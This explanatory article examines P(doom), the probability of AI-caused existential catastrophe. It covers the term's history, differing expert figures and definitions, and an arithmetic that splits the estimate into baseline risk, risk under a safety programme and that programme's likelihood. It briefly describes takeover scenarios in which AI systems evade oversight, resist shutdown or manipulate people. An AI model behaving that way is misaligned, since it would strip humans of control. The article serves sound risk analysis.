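# Splitting a P(doom) estimate into baseline risk and the effect of effort

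## What is P(doom)?

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. People in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, usually state it as a percentage, so "my P(doom) is 20%" means the speaker thinks such a catastrophe is about 20% likely. Each figure is a personal estimate and depends on what that person counts as doom.

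The worry behind P(doom) takes several forms. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios news explainer from September 2026, describes two main routes: people might use very capable AI to build biological or other weapons, or they might lose control of AI systems that evade oversight and resist shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), adds a slower route that requires neither malicious users nor AI that rebels against people. Companies and governments gradually hand decisions over to AI systems until people have no real power left, though nobody intended that result. All these scenarios involve systems more capable than today's. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of human control.

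### A degree of belief

P(doom) cannot be estimated by counting past cases, the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire. There is only one human civilisation, it has not yet built the AI systems in question, and if everyone died, no one would be left to record it. Humanity's long survival is also only weak evidence that the risk is low, because people can only look back on a past in which they survived.

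So the probability in P(doom) is subjective, a degree of belief about a one-off event. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* describes the same 20% as a report of how strongly the speaker expects doom, given what they know, rather than a claim that doom has followed in a fifth of similar cases.

A degree of belief still has a definite meaning, and the standard way to define it is with a bet. If $20 is the most you would pay for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, your probability of rain is 20%. Such a bet doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Degrees of belief also have to be consistent with each other. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think extinction is the more likely of the two. Degrees of belief should also change with evidence according to a fixed rule, which is easiest to see in odds. A probability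 of 20% is odds of one to four. If an experiment gives a result that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, the odds double to two to four, and the probability rises to about 33%. Someone who started at 1% and interprets the result the same way ends up at about 2%. The two still disagree widely because their starting probabilities were so different, even though neither made an arithmetic error.

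Forecasters can show that their degrees of belief deserve some trust by keeping a record of their predictions. If the events a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. But a good record on elections and wars carries over only partly to an event without precedent, and most people who state a P(doom) have no such record.

*What is "p(doom)"?* makes clear that P(doom) is the probability that the catastrophe happens, not the probability that it is unavoidable. Listeners may confuse the two because "doom" sounds like fate. A person can put P(doom) at 50% and also believe that a determined effort would prevent the catastrophe.

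### Catastrophe, extinction and takeover

Extinction means that no humans are left. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the three terms, covering extinction and any other outcome from which humanity could never recover its potential. Grey and Segerie list three ways AI might cause one: direct extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a totalitarian regime that no one can ever remove. They distinguish these from catastrophic risks, which harm roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery. One of their examples is the Black Death, so a disaster of that size would not count as doom on this usage.

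Disempowerment can happen without extinction, so people who use P(doom) for different outcomes can misunderstand each other. A reader illustrated this with an imaginary conversation in the comments on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%. She means that AI systems will take power away from people, and is not especially worried that they will kill everyone. Bob asks why AIs would kill everyone. When Alice asks for his figure, he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. He means only extinction. He thinks disempowerment is about 95% likely and accepts it in exchange for the technology, but Alice leaves believing that he puts it at 5%.

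Alice and Bob expect nearly the same future. They disagree about whether it would be tolerable for people to live on without power, but their two figures don't show this. Extinction could also happen without an AI takeover, for example if a group used AI to design a pathogen. The LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* points out that these different outcomes may call for different remedies. Screening synthetic DNA orders might stop the pathogen but would do little about gradual disempowerment.

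### Where the term came from

The earliest known user of the term, a programmer named Tim Tyler, was sceptical of predictions of doom. In a LessWrong discussion in May 2009, he wrote that people had repeatedly predicted the end of the world and had always been wrong. He noted that the Doomsday Clock had stood at about five minutes to midnight for more than fifty years. He wondered why people had overestimated "p(doom)" so consistently, and suggested that frightening the public is good marketing. He was writing about the end of the world in general, not about AI in particular. Another commenter replied that survivors always find themselves in a world that has not ended. Tyler answered that his evidence was how long the world had lasted.

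In 2010 Tyler applied the term to AI while criticising the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute was funded by donations from people who hoped it would help prevent a disaster with intelligent machines. Tyler argued that anyone who wanted to know p(DOOM) should not ask an organisation whose income depended on a high estimate and whose staff chose to work there because they already believed the probability was high. Other commenters objected that the staff could have earned far more elsewhere, and that he was judging their arguments by their motives. People still raise the complaint about incentives, and a similar one now applies to the companies that build AI, which have a financial interest in a low estimate.

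The next known written use after Tyler's seems to be Rohin Shah's in November 2021. Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter on the subject, used the term in an online conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. MIRI dates the conversation to 6–14 November and published the log as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Shah did not explain the term and Yudkowsky did not ask about it, which suggests that people were already using it in private.

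Before Shah's remark, Yudkowsky had sketched a scenario in which an AI system learns from video games, text and images until it visibly begins to manipulate the people around it. Shah said he could see how this would end in existential catastrophe if the programmers did not worry about such an early warning sign. He called that condition "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that disagreement about it might explain a difference between their figures. Yudkowsky was willing to suppose the programmers would see the warning and understand it. He thought this would not save them, because they would have no real fix and the technology would meanwhile become easier for everyone else to build. The first known use of the modern kind therefore came in a discussion of whether people would respond to the danger and whether a response would help.

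The term reached the wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That year Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, began to warn of its risks, and newspapers started to explain P(doom). By 2024 the term was familiar enough that the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named a record label after it.

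### The figures in circulation

In its September 2026 survey, Axios gave the positions of five well-known people. The table lists each position with the outcome the person had in mind, where their own statement makes it clear.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome in question | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Not specified | Axios, September 2026, without the original date |
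| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25%, the top of his usual range of 10–25% | Things going "really, really badly" | His own words, September 2025 |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 20% | Not specified | Axios, September 2026, without the original date |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate in physics | 10–20% | AI systems taking control from people | His own words, in a broadcast interview |
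| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity | April 2024 |

The odds implied by Yampolskiy's and LeCun's figures differ by a factor of about a hundred million. LeCun has also called any such number a wild guess, while holding that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Yampolskiy has at other times given figures from 99.9% to 99.999999%, and it is hard to see what evidence could favor one over another. Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions, as the third column suggests, and critics such as King hold that this makes the term harmful. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave a more specific estimate than most in the same month as the Axios survey, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

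A single range can leave out a lot about what an expert believes, as Hinton's estimates show. In an interview reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said that he happened to agree with Musk on a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". He called this a wild guess, and claimed with confidence only that the probability was between 1% and 99% and that nearly all experts could accept that much. In June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, he had said that he really thought the risk was above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% in public because other people whose opinions he took into account thought it was lower. The figure above 50% is his own reading of the evidence, while the 10–20% range also allows for the chance that he is wrong and they are right. Both are reasonable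 to report. But averaging the second kind of estimate across a group of experts counts some opinions several times, because each expert has already taken the others' opinions into account.

He also told CNN, in a remark quoted by Axios, that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling." This is probably true of most of the estimates in the table, but a few people build their figure from parts. Bengio, for example, arrived at about 20% in July 2023. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn that ability against humanity on a large scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so other considerations presumably lowered the total. The parts are still judgements, but a critic can dispute them one at a time.

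### What a listener cannot learn from the number

In September 2026, the software engineer known as 15, who founded the voice-synthesis site 15.ai, put the chance that AI will have made humans extinct by 2100 below 1% because he expects humanity will always find ways to intervene. Another person might give the same figure because they think machines will never have the means or the motive to destroy us. The two would agree on any bet about extinction, but 15 is counting on other people to do a great deal of preventive work that the other person thinks is unnecessary. If that work stopped, 15 would have to raise his estimate.

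High figures have the same problem. One speaker says 90% because she believes the technical problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time, while another says 90% because he thinks it is quite solvable but expects governments and companies not to make the effort. A donor or someone choosing a career hears the same number from both, though only the second speaker's view implies that more help could change much. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* proposed separating doom "under present conditions" from doom overall, which means asking each speaker for more than one number. Without that separation, a person who expects a strong response to the danger and a person who expects none can give the same P(doom).

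## Why do people with the same figure mean different things?

In 2023 three AI researchers each gave a figure of about 20%, but for different outcomes. Yoshua Bengio meant the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic." Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind was answering an interviewer's question about how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. Paul Christiano meant the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes all three.

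In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King blamed this kind of confusion on what speakers leave out: which outcome they count, by when, whether they assume advanced AI will arrive, and whether the figure is their view before or after allowing for other people's. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version added that speakers also rarely say what they expect people to do about the danger.

### Which outcome counts

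People asked Christiano for the probability of a really bad outcome so often that in 2023 he published separate answers to several versions of the question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* charts how his numbers fit together.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
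| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without takeover; 15% other ways |

The 15% in the last row covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or, in Christiano's words as quoted in the same post, "driving ourselves crazy." Any of the three totals could be called his P(doom). The 22% and the 20% are close in size but measure different outcomes. They overlap by only 11 percentage points, because in about half of the takeovers he has in mind, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. One reader, who put the chance of irreversible damage at 80–90%, had believed Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. When he saw the 46%, he found that they disagreed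 less than he had thought. Christiano warned against reading much into the exact values, saying that he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days.

Other speakers define doom so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, interviewed the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan. Narayanan gave a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by 2050, but put his P(doom) for the same date at "literally zero." He evidently does not count leaving biology behind as dying. A LessWrong writer who attacked the term in 2026 had met people with an even stricter definition. They thought AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity, but called their P(doom) roughly zero because they expected AI to keep a few thousand people alive for study.

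Some figures cover other risks besides AI. When a reader asked King where nuclear war and engineered pandemics belonged, he agreed that one person might report a high P(doom) out of fear of bioterrorism and another might take it as fear of AI. In a comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Christiano advised dropping the general terms in most conversations and naming the outcome the speaker has in mind, such as extinction or takeover.

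### By when

Two people have put the danger at around 50%, but over different periods. Nate Soares told an interviewer in 2026 that he saw a more than 50% chance that "we don't have a decade," and Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* adds that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, also said 50%, but over an undefined period. Someone who shared Mostaque's view might sensibly keep saving for retirement. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman uses P(doom) to mean the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future.

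The deadline attached to a figure can also change when people repeat it. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted him correctly but a few lines later restated the figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030," which cuts the period from ten years to about four. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% over four years and about 65% over a century. That assumption is crude, because many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger in the few years after the first extremely capable systems appear. If those systems arrive soon, the ten-year and hundred-year figures could be almost equal.

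Hinton's statements suggest that such figures can't support much arithmetic. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives his estimate as a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. In September 2026 a BBC journalist asked him about a chance of more than 10%, potentially within one decade, and NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he found 10% "not an unreasonable estimate." Taken literally, the two statements would put at least half of his thirty-year risk in the first ten years, which he probably did not intend. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he told the Guardian in October 2026 that he was not making a prediction, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the risk to that of a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get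 into.

Professional forecasters avoid the problem by fixing the event and the date in advance. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that asks AI forecasting systems how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance of that largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses as the years pass, and they might learn something about the larger ones from the results.

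### Whether advanced AI arrives

In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%." His estimate did not account for when, or whether, such AI would exist, while Bengio's 20% included the chance that it would not arrive within a decade.

A simple product connects the two kinds of figure. If only advanced AI could cause the catastrophe, then

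P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(advanced AI by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050, given that it arrives by then).

Someone who is certain that advanced AI will arrive by 2050, and thinks it has a 20% chance of ending in disaster by then, has a P(doom) of 20%. So does someone who thinks it has only a 25% chance of arriving by then but an 80% chance of ending in disaster if it does. In an argument, the first might defend the safety of AI systems, while the second might doubt that anyone can build them. King pointed out that the subject of the argument changes with the condition attached to the estimate. One pair of people may really disagree about whether language models can lead to human-level AI, another about whether human-level AI would quickly become superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and a third about how hard it is to make a superintelligence pursue what its builders intend.

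News reports can easily obscure the conditions attached to a forecast. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if people build it without more robust alignment, meaning better ways to make AI systems do what people want. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him in full, but in an article about people's overall odds of catastrophe. He gave no probability that people will build superintelligence, or that they will do so without more robust alignment, so his statement is compatible with a high or low P(doom).

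### Whose opinion

Hinton is the clearest case of one person holding both kinds of estimate. He puts P(doom) above 50% on his own reading of the evidence, and at 10–20% after allowing for colleagues who worry less. The LessWrong critic of 2026 described a wider gap in his own thinking. He fails every time he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without some mysterious breakthrough, and in that sense his P(doom) is 100%. It falls a great deal once he allows for his own ignorance.

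He used a jar of beans to show how averaging adjusted figures counts some opinions twice. Suppose the first person to guess the number of beans writes 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, sees the first guess, and cautiously writes 3,000 instead. The expert may have improved his own guess, but the average of the two answers is now 2,000 rather than 3,000. A reader objected that people can also allow for their ignorance by looking for comparable events, such as the meeting of modern humans and Neanderthals, instead of copying others, and the critic conceded the point. A listener therefore needs to know both whether a speaker adjusted their figure and what they adjusted it for.

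He would rather hear what changed someone's mind. He imagined a pessimist who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, then lowers them to 9 to 1 after learning of a promising safety technique. Asked for his P(doom), the pessimist says 90%, which sounds like despair. But he has just found evidence that favours survival by a factor of eleven, and a listener with more moderate starting odds could use that evidence without sharing his pessimism.

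### What the speaker expects people to do

*In partial defence of p(doom)* is unusual in stating what response its figure assumes. It puts P(doom) at around 80% and attributes most of the remaining 20% to the possibility that the US government stops everyone on the planet from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Without that possibility, the figure would be close to 100%. Software engineer 15, whose estimate was below 1%, was also counting on people to step in. The two figures don't show whether the paper and the engineer disagree about the danger itself or only about how reliably people will respond to it.

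The LessWrong critic had met people whose reasoning was much like 15's. They agreed that charging ahead would be extremely dangerous, but they gave a low number because they thought humanity was not that stupid and would slow down in time. A listener is likely to take such a number as permission to relax, but the speaker believes things will go well only if people are careful. If enough listeners relax for this reason, the forecast no longer holds.

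Someone who replied to him suggested that the opposite mistake is also common. In this view, many people who state a P(doom) are giving the probability of doom if nobody acts, and have not averaged over the ways the world might react. Nobody seems to have counted how many people do this. If many do, published lists of figures mix two quantities, and some of the high figures are warnings about what would happen without a response rather than forecasts.

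When a reader asked Christiano whether his numbers assumed that people would try to prevent the danger, he said they did. He guessed that the probability of takeover by systems that humans build would be 50% if no one tried to avoid it, compared with his published 15%. He added that "no effort" is hard to define, since companies would take some precautions just to make a product that works.

Critics also worry that a bare figure encourages fatalism. *What is "p(doom)"?* reports the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen's complaint that people in the AI industry treat the probability as fixed regardless of what they do. The LessWrong critic illustrated the problem by asking readers how likely they were to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An observer might estimate that, but the reader decides whether to say it. Similarly, when the head of an AI company predicts that rivals will not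 slow down, the rivals learn that this company does not expect cooperation and probably does not plan to offer it. *If Anyone Builds It* raises a related concern about high figures. If listeners hear "can't prevent it" when speakers mean "won't prevent it", the misunderstanding could help cause the catastrophe.

People forecast their own behaviour all the time, so the Zimbabwe example is weaker evidence than it seems. One reader replied that he can truthfully put the chance near zero, because he is alone at his computer and doesn't intend to speak. Another compared the situation to a school football team playing top professionals. The captain should try as hard as possible to win and look for unusual tactics, but would be foolish to expect a victory. Someone can therefore expect to fail and still decide to try. Listeners can mistake a forecast for a decision about whether to try, but a speaker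 can prevent this by stating what response the forecast assumes.

### Yudkowsky's replacement question

Yudkowsky has asked people to stop trading P(doom) figures. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he said that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what is going on, and that a useful probability of doom would have to depend on a choice of action. He also thought that most people lack the forecasting practice to state such a number meaningfully, and he compared the way people use it to an astrological sign. He proposed asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

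One reader's answer conveyed two beliefs that a P(doom) of 80% would not have. The reader thought a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between the United States and China, would be enough if human-level AI requires vastly more computing power than the largest current models. If someone could build it for less than $50 million using ideas that fit into a few papers, the reader thought perhaps no policy would be enough. So this reader sees no remedy short of a halt, and thinks that whether a halt would work depends on the cost of training.

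Other readers found the question hard to use. Some could not tell whose policy it meant, since it could cover a United Nations treaty, a US regulation or a change of heart among the leading researchers. The most serious objection was that policies usually change the probability of extinction rather than settle whether it happens, and the question does not say whether a policy has to bring the risk down to 10%, 1% or zero. A defender of the question, who wanted people to talk about what was broken, compared this to being told that a new hinge would fix a door and insisting that it only had a certain probability of fixing it. But a door is much easier to understand than the future of a civilisation. Another reader imagined someone in 1920 asking for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years, and thought it more sensible to ask which policies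 would best support peace.

The objection is right for anyone choosing between partial measures. A programme that lowered the risk from 20% to 15% would be very valuable, but nobody would name it in answer to Yudkowsky's question. Readers suggested changing the question to ask, for example, which policy would make AI no longer the world's most urgent problem, or would bring the risk down to about the level of nuclear war. Each of these versions still sets a threshold and so leaves out measures that fall short of it. One participant said that he mostly works with the probability of a bad outcome given a particular strategy for reducing the risk, which lets him compare strategies directly.

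A figure for doom "under present conditions" could greatly overstate the danger, because developers will probably not build superintelligence with present techniques. A participant also predicted that people would quote the figure without the condition, as though it were a forecast.

### The case for asking anyway

Shapira regularly asks guests on his show "What's your P(doom)?", and he defended the question in a reply to the LessWrong critic. He granted that if everyone's figure lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% versus 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or reject the question. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Shapira found that this made their dispute much clearer and explained their opposing policies well. Their odds differ by a factor of at least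 nine thousand, which is far too large to be explained by differences of definition like the one between Christiano's 20% and his 46%. Shapira claims only that the answer gives about one bit of information, enough to tell a listener where to start.

Words are not necessarily clearer than numbers. *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that "I'm optimistic" may mean below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. Another defender had met cheerful AI safety researchers who, when asked for a number, said they thought humanity would probably not survive. They had stopped volunteering this view because they had stated it so often, not because they were hiding it.

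The number is less helpful if the conversation ends there. In Shapira's interview with Narayanan, the segment on defining doom begins almost eighteen minutes after Shapira asks for the figure. Harford doubts that the ritual exchange of estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. He tells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners forecast the world's total demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes or laptops. King was more concerned with how the public would react. He argued that most people find explicit probabilities odd, and that adding them to an already strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. He would rather tell a general audience that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

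Another reader's defence, unlike Shapira's, answers the charge of fatalism. He estimated that P(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible choices, and concluded that a figure that ignores one's own choices is accurate enough for almost everyone. Someone objected that many people think international action would lower the risk substantially. He agreed, but said that his greatest efforts would hardly change whether such action happened. Others compared this to refusing to vote. They argued that the people who could bring about international action are all individuals, and that many of them are deciding in similar ways for similar reasons.

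He is probably right about the size of his own influence, at least if he does not run a government or an AI company. But changing the chance that eight billion people die by 0.01 percentage points changes the expected number of deaths by 800,000. An effect far too small to alter anyone's stated P(doom) can therefore still matter to someone deciding whether to act.

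## How can one figure be split into baseline risk and the effect of effort?

Christiano puts the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, and says it would be 50% if no one tried to prevent it. The 35-point gap is how much he expects people's efforts to reduce the risk. But the two numbers don't show how much effort he expects, or how low the risk would go if people tried much harder.

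A simple split uses three numbers. The baseline risk, R0, is the probability of catastrophe if nobody makes any further effort to prevent it. R1 is the probability of catastrophe if people carry out a specified programme of sustained effort, such as a decade of well-funded safety research with enforced limits on the most dangerous development. The third number, q, is the probability that they carry out the programme. The arithmetic works for any definition of "no further effort", as long as the definition stays fixed.

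Suppose Ben imagines 1,000 equally likely futures. He thinks the programme goes ahead in 500 of them and doesn't in the other 500. Without it, he puts the risk at 38%, so 190 of those futures end in catastrophe. With it, he puts the risk at 2%, which adds another 10. That makes 200 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, so Ben's P(doom) is 20%. In general,

overall risk = (1 − q) × R0 + q × R1.

The same formula can also take the form

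overall risk = R0 − q × (R0 − R1).

Here R0 − R1 is the achievable reduction, which is how much the whole programme would lower the risk. Overall risk is the baseline minus the part of that reduction that the speaker expects to happen.

### Three people who say 20%

Anna and Clara also have a P(doom) of 20%, for different reasons.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the programme (R0) | 22% | 38% | 90% |
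| Risk with the programme (R1) | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of the programme (q) | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Overall risk | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Achievable reduction | 4 points | 36 points | 80 points |
| Overall risk if q rises by 0.1 | 19.6% | 16.4% | 12% |

Anna thinks the danger is moderate and that the programme would hardly affect it. Ben thinks the programme would remove nearly all the danger, but that there is an even chance anyone will carry it out. Clara thinks catastrophe is close to certain without the programme, but is fairly confident that people will carry it out. If a campaign made the programme more likely by 10 percentage points, overall risk would fall by 0.4 points on Anna's numbers, 3.6 on Ben's and 8 on Clara's, which is twenty times the reduction on Anna's.

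Someone who hears only "20%" has one equation with three unknowns (the baseline, R1 and q) and can't work out their values. Any baseline above 20% and any R1 below 20% will give that total for some value of q. In the most extreme case, the speaker is certain of catastrophe without the programme, certain of safety with it, and 80% sure that the programme will happen.

A second number narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle them. If a speaker says 20% and gives the programme a 50% chance, the baseline can't be above 40%, but Anna and Ben both still fit. Christiano's two numbers also leave a range of possibilities. If his estimates concern a single programme that either happens or doesn't, he must think it at least 70% likely. The programme would have to eliminate the risk if he thinks it 70% likely, and would leave a risk of 15% if he is certain it will happen.

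Very low figures are a little more informative. For example, someone with a P(doom) of 1% and a baseline of 50% would have to think the programme is at least 98% likely. The software engineer 15, who trusts humanity to keep finding ways to intervene, may be an example.

The achievable reduction also differs from the improvement still available. Clara's achievable reduction is the largest of the three, but her 20% estimate already includes most of it. If the programme became certain, her overall risk would fall from 20% to 10%, while Ben's would fall from 20% to 2%. If the programme collapsed, Clara's risk would rise to 90% and Ben's to 38%. Clara has much more to lose from a failed programme than to gain from a guaranteed one, so she might reasonably spend her time protecting the support it already has.

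### Points, proportions and odds

The programme's absolute reduction in risk is 80 percentage points for Clara and 36 for Ben. Its relative reduction, the proportion of the baseline it removes, is larger for Ben, at about 95%, than for Clara (89%) or Anna (18%). The expected number of lives saved depends on the absolute reduction. A new safety technique that halved the risk would cut 45 percentage points from Clara's baseline but only 11 from Anna's.

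Relative reductions are useful when people agree about how well a remedy works but not about the size of the danger. If two researchers both think a technique would prevent half of all catastrophes, each can apply that proportion to their own baseline. But the proportion may depend on the baseline. A technique that stops most accidents with moderately unreliable systems could be useless against a system that deliberately hides what it is doing, and someone may have a high baseline because they expect systems of that kind.

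How large the effect looks also depends on whether it is compared with the original risk or the original chance of survival. Reducing the risk from 90% to 80% removes a ninth of the risk but doubles the chance of survival. Both descriptions are correct, so an advocate of the effort could cite the doubling and a critic could cite the ninth.

Yudkowsky has used log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, to measure the effect of effort. In the exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a reader suggested that people began trading P(doom) figures because of his essay *Death with Dignity*. He replied that the essay was about fighting for changes in log-odds and that he had never tried to give an absolute number in it. Subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds divides the odds by a fixed factor. Halving the odds of catastrophe lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, but only from 99%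 to about 98%. On this scale, somebody who considers catastrophe almost certain can still recognise real progress. The scale is poor for comparing projects, because it treats a 17-point reduction in probability and a one-point reduction as equal.

### Achievable reduction and marginal effect

Few donors could pay for a whole programme. Suppose instead that a grant raises the chance of the programme by a tenth of a percentage point, from 50% to 50.1%. On Ben's numbers, overall risk falls by 0.001 × 36 points, which is 0.036 points or 3.6 basis points. The same increase is worth 0.4 basis points on Anna's numbers and 8 on Clara's. This is the grant's marginal effect, and for a grant of this kind,

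marginal effect = change in q × achievable reduction.

A grant may therefore do little even when a large reduction is achievable. A treaty between the United States and China might lower the risk by 80 points, but a donor who can't make the treaty more likely would get nothing for the money. The same is true if another funder would have paid for the work anyway.

Money can also change R0 and R1. A donor who improves a programme that is already likely to happen lowers R1, and each point off R1 takes q points off overall risk, or 0.875 points for Clara. If the donor instead paid for precautions that would only matter if the programme never started, each point off R0 would take just 0.125 points off Clara's overall figure. Ben gives the programme a 50% chance, so for him a point off either R0 or R1 would lower overall risk by half a point.

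Real effort also comes in more than two amounts. With several possible levels, overall risk is the risk at each level multiplied by the chance of that level, added up:

overall risk = p1 × R(e1) + p2 × R(e2) + … + pn × R(en).

Here e1 to en are the levels of effort, p1 to pn are their probabilities, which add up to 1, and R(e) is the risk at a given level. If effort can vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance of no further effort, with a risk of 40%; a 50% chance of modest effort, with a risk of 16%; and a 25% chance of major effort, with a risk of 8%. Multiplying each risk by its probability and adding the results gives 10% + 8% + 2%, which is 20% again.

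With more than two levels of effort, a project's marginal effect depends on which levels it shifts probability between and how much risk falls from one to the other, so "10 points more likely" doesn't fully describe a change. Moving 10 points of probability from no effort to modest effort lowers overall risk by 2.4 points, while moving 10 points from modest to major effort lowers it by 0.8.

### When danger causes effort

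In the calculations so far, R1 is the risk that would follow if someone brought the programme about. This can be very different from "the risk given that the programme happens", though many people would hear the two as the same. Governments might launch a huge safety programme because an AI system had just done something frightening. Learning of the programme would then be a reason to think the danger was greater, even if the programme helped.

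Statisticians deal with this by giving every possible future two potential outcomes, one with the programme and one without it. Only one of the two happens. The effect of the programme is the average difference between the two outcomes across all futures. Comparing the futures where people carry out the programme with the futures where they don't can give a different answer, because the two groups may not have been equally dangerous to begin with.

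Suppose AI safety is equally likely to be a hard problem or an easy one. If it is hard, alarming evidence appears early and usually provokes a response.

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% |
| Risk without the programme | 60% | 10% |
| Risk with the programme | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of the programme | 80% | 20% |

The programme lowers the risk in both hard and easy futures. The average risk would be 22.5% if the programme happened in every future and 35% if it happened in none, so its causal effect is to lower the risk by 12.5 percentage points. But 80% of the futures with a programme are hard, so the risk in them is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%, or 33%. Of the futures without a programme, 80% are easy, so the risk in them is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%. Comparing 33% with 20% would wrongly suggest that the programme raises the risk.

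The basic formula still gives the correct total if R0 and R1 are conditional risks: half of 20% plus half of 33% is 26.5%. With the causal risks of 35% and 22.5%, it gives 28.75%, which is too high because the formula ignores that the programme is more likely to happen where it would prevent the most risk. But Anna, Ben and Clara need the causal risks to work out what a campaign would achieve by raising q. They can use one set of numbers for both purposes only if they would learn nothing new about the danger from the programme's launch.

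The bias can also go the other way. Countries that agree on a safety programme are probably better than average at cooperating, and might have handled AI well even without the programme. In that case, futures with a programme look safer partly because the countries in them cooperate well, and the comparison exaggerates the programme's effect. Both biases are plausible for AI, and it's hard to say which is larger.

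### The same problem in prediction markets

Conditional prediction markets show how easily people can confuse the two kinds of probability. In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, and people read the price as the event's probability. In a conditional market, the organisers refund every bet unless some other event happens first. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, in which such markets would guide government decisions. Traders would bet on how things will go if a policy passes and if it fails, and the government would choose the option with the better forecast.

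The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these prices give P(A|B), the probability of A when someone observes B, while a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if someone makes B happen. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all.

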